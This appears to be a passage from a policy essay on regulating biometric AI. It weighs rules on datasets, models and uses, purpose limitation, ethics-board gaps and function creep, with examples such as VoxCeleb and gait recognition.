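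Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a model that detects depression and was trained on recordings of psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve diagnosis. An insurer or a company that screens job applicants might later obtain it. The patients may lose no privacy, because the model need not reveal anything about them. The applicants cannot object to the use of their data in training, because the model was not trained on it. Data-protection rights over the recordings therefore do little for the people most likely to be harmed, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to treat control of the model as a source of power in itself.

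General-purpose models are hard to fit into this proposal. If the developers of an image model like CLIP gave its purpose as "analysing images", the rule would allow almost anything, including emotion recognition. If they had to list every use, they would probably leave out many harmless ones. Regulators could reject vague purposes, as they already do for data, or require developers to list prohibited uses. But developers do not always know what their models can do. For example, DINO can match irises, although its developers trained it on ordinary web images and did not intend that use.

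Enforcement would also be difficult, especially once people can download a model. A statement of purpose would have to stay with each copy, but licence conditions often get lost when people adapt models. A legal duty would give regulators more power than a licence does, but they would still have to discover the misuse.

The rule could also block useful work. A hospital might want to adapt the depression model to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease, and a small research team might abandon the idea if it needed legal advice first. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal allows compatible purposes, but regulators who interpreted "compatible" narrowly would block the hospital's project, while a broad interpretation might allow the insurer's use.

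A more basic objection is that purpose limitation only stops people from changing a model's purpose, so they can still choose a harmful one at the start. An insurer that openly trained its own model to detect depression in applicants would satisfy the rule. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could reply that few patients would volunteer their recordings for that, which would make the model harder to build. That reply is weaker for scraped recordings, since a company that copies voices from the web does not need volunteers. Stopping such a company would take another rule, either on collecting the recordings or on what insurers may do with the results.

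## Should rules attach to the dataset, the model or the use

Suppose a company copies voice recordings from the web, trains a model on them to detect depression, and uses the model to screen job applicants. A law could stop the company at any of those steps. Few writers want rules at only one step, but they disagree about which step matters most. The choice affects who has to notice a new use and how early.

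### The case for each

A dataset is easiest to control before copies spread. Microsoft could have kept MS-Celeb-1M private with a single decision in 2016. A few years later, undoing the release would have meant removing a torrent, several cleaned versions and at least 21 code repositories offering models trained on the photos.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues against laws that single out AI models by their size or the computing power used to train them, because a small model with the right data can beat a much larger one. On a test in which models outline the object a phrase describes, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, about 18 times as large, scored 73.4. The paper also argues that careful data selection can prevent a harmful ability before money is spent on training, and that existing laws on personal data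 already apply.

In the 2025 benchmark of 27 general-purpose models, the best had 7 billion parameters but did far worse at face recognition than a specialised model. A rule covering only models above a size threshold would have exempted the specialised model.

Controlling data works less well when developers can substitute other data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that data probably won't be the main limit on the most advanced models, partly because developers can generate their own. It suggests that controlling data is more effective when a risky ability depends on a specialised source. Gait recognition fits this description because labelled recordings of people walking are scarce, unlike ordinary web pictures. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also identifies data as a possible target for rules, since limits on computing power may fail once cheap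 models perform nearly as well as the best ones.

One argument for regulating models is that deleting a dataset leaves the models trained on it unchanged. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a careful consent process may not give people control over the model. Serpentine, a London gallery, worked with 15 British choirs to make a dataset for training AI, and it appointed a data steward and took legal advice. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition, and they have no simple way to withdraw from it. People in a scraped dataset are worse off because nobody asked them about the training either.

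Attaching rules to the model also has the advantage that developers can test it. But Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that tests before release miss a growing share of what a system can do. The system may become more capable later through extra computing power, better software around the model, or access to restricted data and equipment. A face archive can add capabilities in a similar way. The same face model can unlock a phone or, when connected to Clearview's billions of images, help name a stranger, and a test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to keep model testing and add other rules.

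A rule on uses can allow a cancer clinic to estimate how old a patient's face looks and forbid a life insurer to do the same. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that privacy laws are wrong to give special protection to categories such as health or biometric data. Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, as the experiments that guessed people's politics from profile photos support, so nearly all personal data could end up in the protected categories. Solove would instead match protection to harm and risk, including the risk from collecting data. Under that approach, a company that has gathered billions of faces is not excused because it has not yet misused them.

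Perault (2025) goes further in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no separate rules on how to make them. The article appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules on development. The hammer comparison suits fraud better than biometrics, because many disputed biometric uses are legal. Even in the EU, a company may estimate a customer's mood during a call if it meets certain conditions.

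A commentary in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as an example of regulation that focuses on outcomes rather than technology. But HIPAA applies to hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, so it would not normally cover an app that estimated strangers' health from scraped photos.

### Foreseeing a new use

Anyone who reviews a dataset at its creation has to guess what other people will do with it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that creators answer a standard set of questions about every dataset, covering consent, ethical review, other tasks the dataset could serve and tasks it should not serve. But they admit that creators cannot generally "anticipate every possible use (or misuse)".

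The January 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes two sample datasheets, one of them for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Shortly afterward, the pandemic led other researchers to add masks to those faces. The paper's questions for dataset creators include whether they saved the raw data, for instance "to support unanticipated future uses". Saving it is good scientific practice, but it also lets the holder of a face collection extract locations or moods later.

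Models raise the same difficulty. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asks how a regulator certifying a system could predict what it will do with a tool that does not yet exist, and recommends continuous evaluation instead.

The usual reply is that review can happen again at each reuse, because whoever reuses a dataset already knows the new purpose. The Oxford researchers who made VoxCeleb, for example, knew they were turning a list of faces into a voice dataset, and their own group had collected the faces.

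*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) already tells developers to record whether a new use fits the conditions under which they obtained the data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns general models trained on brain recordings, is stricter. It says developers should avoid a dataset if the original consent did not contemplate such training, unless they get further authorisation or have a robust justification. Both leave the check to the developer, who usually wants to go ahead.

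### What ethics boards examine

University review committees could provide a more independent check. In the United States, these are institutional review boards, which work under a regulation called the Common Rule. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* explains that the regulation covers federally funded research on people and requires informed consent, board review and a promise of compliance from the institution. The regulation usually doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

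University research on scraped faces often escapes ethics review too. *ESR* (2021), which describes an additional review at Stanford, reports that review boards like Stanford's do not count a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm. According to *Web Scraping for Research* (2024), boards also generally exempt or exclude studies of data that is publicly available or was already collected for another purpose. Reusing data can therefore reduce scrutiny when a new check would be most useful.

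Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) says that even data that identifies people may qualify for exemption, and gives material searchable online as an example of public data. An American board could well have exempted VoxCeleb on that basis, since anyone can watch the interviews. An advisory committee whose recommendations appear on the US health department's site (HHS, 2022) found the rules ambiguous on this point. It warned against assuming that the traditional meanings of "private" and "public" apply online, where people increasingly have to share information to take part.

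A full review might not have objected to VoxCeleb either. Review boards focus on direct effects on the people studied, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), and copying an interview does no direct harm to the person in it.

Conference checklists have similar gaps. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) marks the question about ethics approval as not applicable because the study analysed only public data. A team studying speaker recognition on YouTube videos could give the same answer. A checklist reproduced in *FAME* (2025) includes a question about safeguards for scraped datasets, but its specific advice on them covers only unsafe images.

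Stanford requires researchers to complete an additional review of risks to society before they receive certain grants. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* recommends a similar requirement for a programme that would give American academics computing power and data. Researchers would need ethical approval to use the resource, and would face extra scrutiny before releasing a derivative dataset or a pre-trained model, since that comes close to republishing the data. The requirements would not affect anyone who downloaded the data elsewhere.

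### Function creep and ordinary reuse

Most reuse is ordinary, so reviewing every case would waste effort. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) offers a way to pick out the cases that need discussion. It defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Koops distinguishes it from innovation because the change is one of kind and people have not sufficiently acknowledged this.

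Using the names in a face dataset to label voices is a change of kind, and so is using a face archive to estimate moods, but removing duplicate photos is not. The definition does not settle whether such a change is wrong. Training a medical model on actors' photos from a film database was also a change of kind, and many people might accept it after hearing the reasons.

It is harder to judge whether a change of purpose was acknowledged. The VoxCeleb team published its method in full, so other researchers could see the change, but the speakers probably could not. Most of the academic datasets would pass a test that required openness only among experts.

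Kornweitz objects in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep is normal for such systems, because companies build them to be repurposed. Kornweitz also doubts that anyone can find the danger just by looking at what a system does. When the UN's World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retaliation from the government. Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

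If repurposing is normal, it makes sense to schedule reviews instead of waiting for someone to notice a change. Kornweitz reports that Koops recommends regular reassessment, in which those responsible must either justify a change or make it more acceptable. The workload would depend on what triggers a review. Peng and colleagues found about 10,500 papers citing three datasets or their derivatives, far too many to review, but they examined only 41 derivatives. Reviewing each of those before release would have been manageable, and by their judgement about half would have given reviewers something to discuss.

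### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of rule to five cases. A check is "in time" if it comes before anyone could use the new ability on people.

| Case | Check on the dataset | Check on the model | Check on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face lists to VoxCeleb | In time if the university or a privacy regulator had repeated it when the Oxford group reused the names. Misses voices labelled from sound alone. | In time if developers tested each later voice model. Misses the speakers whose recordings were already in the dataset. | In time if the operator of a voice search had to justify it. Misses the copying of the interviews. |
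| Web images to gait recognition | Too early for Meta's web pictures, which had no link to gait. In time for the labelled walks, if their owners controlled access. Misses new recordings. | Too early for Meta's image model. In time for the gait system, by its developers. Misses retraining on other footage. | In time if camera operators needed approval. Misses secret use, since people cannot tell that a camera is measuring their walk. |
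| Face embeddings to trait inference | Too early. The photos' publisher would have reviewed face recognition. Misses the small labelled set that a trait classifier needs. | In time if the developer ran such classifiers before release. Misses traits that nobody tested. | In time if a regulator enforced a ban on inferring the trait. Misses governments that want the inference. |
| General-purpose models | Too early. The developer would have seen ordinary captioned pictures. Misses abilities that captions do not mention. | In time for hosted models, by the developer or outside testers. Misses what people add after downloading a model. | In time for businesses, which would check their own uses. Misses private users. |
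| A firm extending its own archive | In time if a regulator had acted when the firm began collecting. Misses firms beyond the regulator's reach. | Rarely useful. The supplier of a location or number-plate model would find nothing alarming. Misses the archive it will run on. | In time if the firm had to tell a regulator before adding a feature. Misses features it keeps quiet. |

Dataset checks work best when the new use depends on one particular collection, such as VoxCeleb's list of names or the firm's archive. They work poorly for general-purpose models, whose developers never repurpose a face collection. The gait case falls between the two, because web pictures helped but the system also needed labelled recordings of people walking. A regulator trying to slow gait recognition would achieve more by controlling access to those recordings than by examining 142 million web pictures.

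Testing the model is most useful when a biometric ability appears during training. Testers still have to decide what to look for, but a fixed list of tests would leave them less to predict. If developers had routinely tested every image model on faces, irises and gait, they would have found DINO's ability to match irises without suspecting it beforehand. The list would need updating, and it would not cover what people do with a model after downloading it.

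Checks on use come at the best time, but they depend on somebody finding out about the use. This is easiest when a company advertises the product, and hardest when a police force or a firm adds a field to its own database. These checks also mainly protect the people the system is used on, and do little for those whose recordings trained it.

When a firm has its own archive, it may be simpler to regulate the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for developers of the most advanced AI, because the relevant properties of models change too quickly for lawmakers to keep up. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. The paper explicitly leaves face recognition aside. A spending threshold meant for companies that pay hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a system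 would probably miss a company as small as Clearview. A threshold based on how many people a company has on file would fit better. Companies above it could then have to report each new capability, whichever photos or models they used.

### What each option costs

Strict dataset rules burden researchers the most. The guidance on brain recordings recommends that anyone who combines datasets follow the strictest terms among them, at least for now. A team that pooled nine speaker collections would then have to treat the whole pool as non-commercial if one collection ruled out commercial use. Datasheets also take time, and Gebru and colleagues warn that they can expose an organisation to legal risk. They also found that product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together.

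Without free data, small developers would also have to pay for standard speech recordings, as companies did before VoxCeleb, while a large platform may have recordings from its own users. A complete ban on reuse would also have stopped FaceAge, the medical model trained mostly on scraped photos. A review could have let it go ahead after some delay.

Perault argues that rules on models favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance while a start-up cannot. This is a fair objection to licensing or long safety plans, but a weaker one to requiring a few biometric tests, since a university team managed to test the embeddings of 41 models. Testing what a downloadable model can do after further training would cost more, and small developers might need help with it.

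Destroying a finished model is more drastic because everyone who relies on it loses it, including people who use it for harmless work. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, cites an argument that this may not be necessary for large models that are already trained. The audit also notes that many models trained on images and text can recognise celebrities, and so could count as face-recognition tools. Regulators would remove many useful models if they ordered all of these destroyed.

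Rules on use give researchers and developers more freedom but shift compliance work to their customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because the cost of complying discourages people from adopting the technology. A hospital could probably handle the paperwork for a face-age tool, but a small clinic might choose not to use the tool even if it would help patients.
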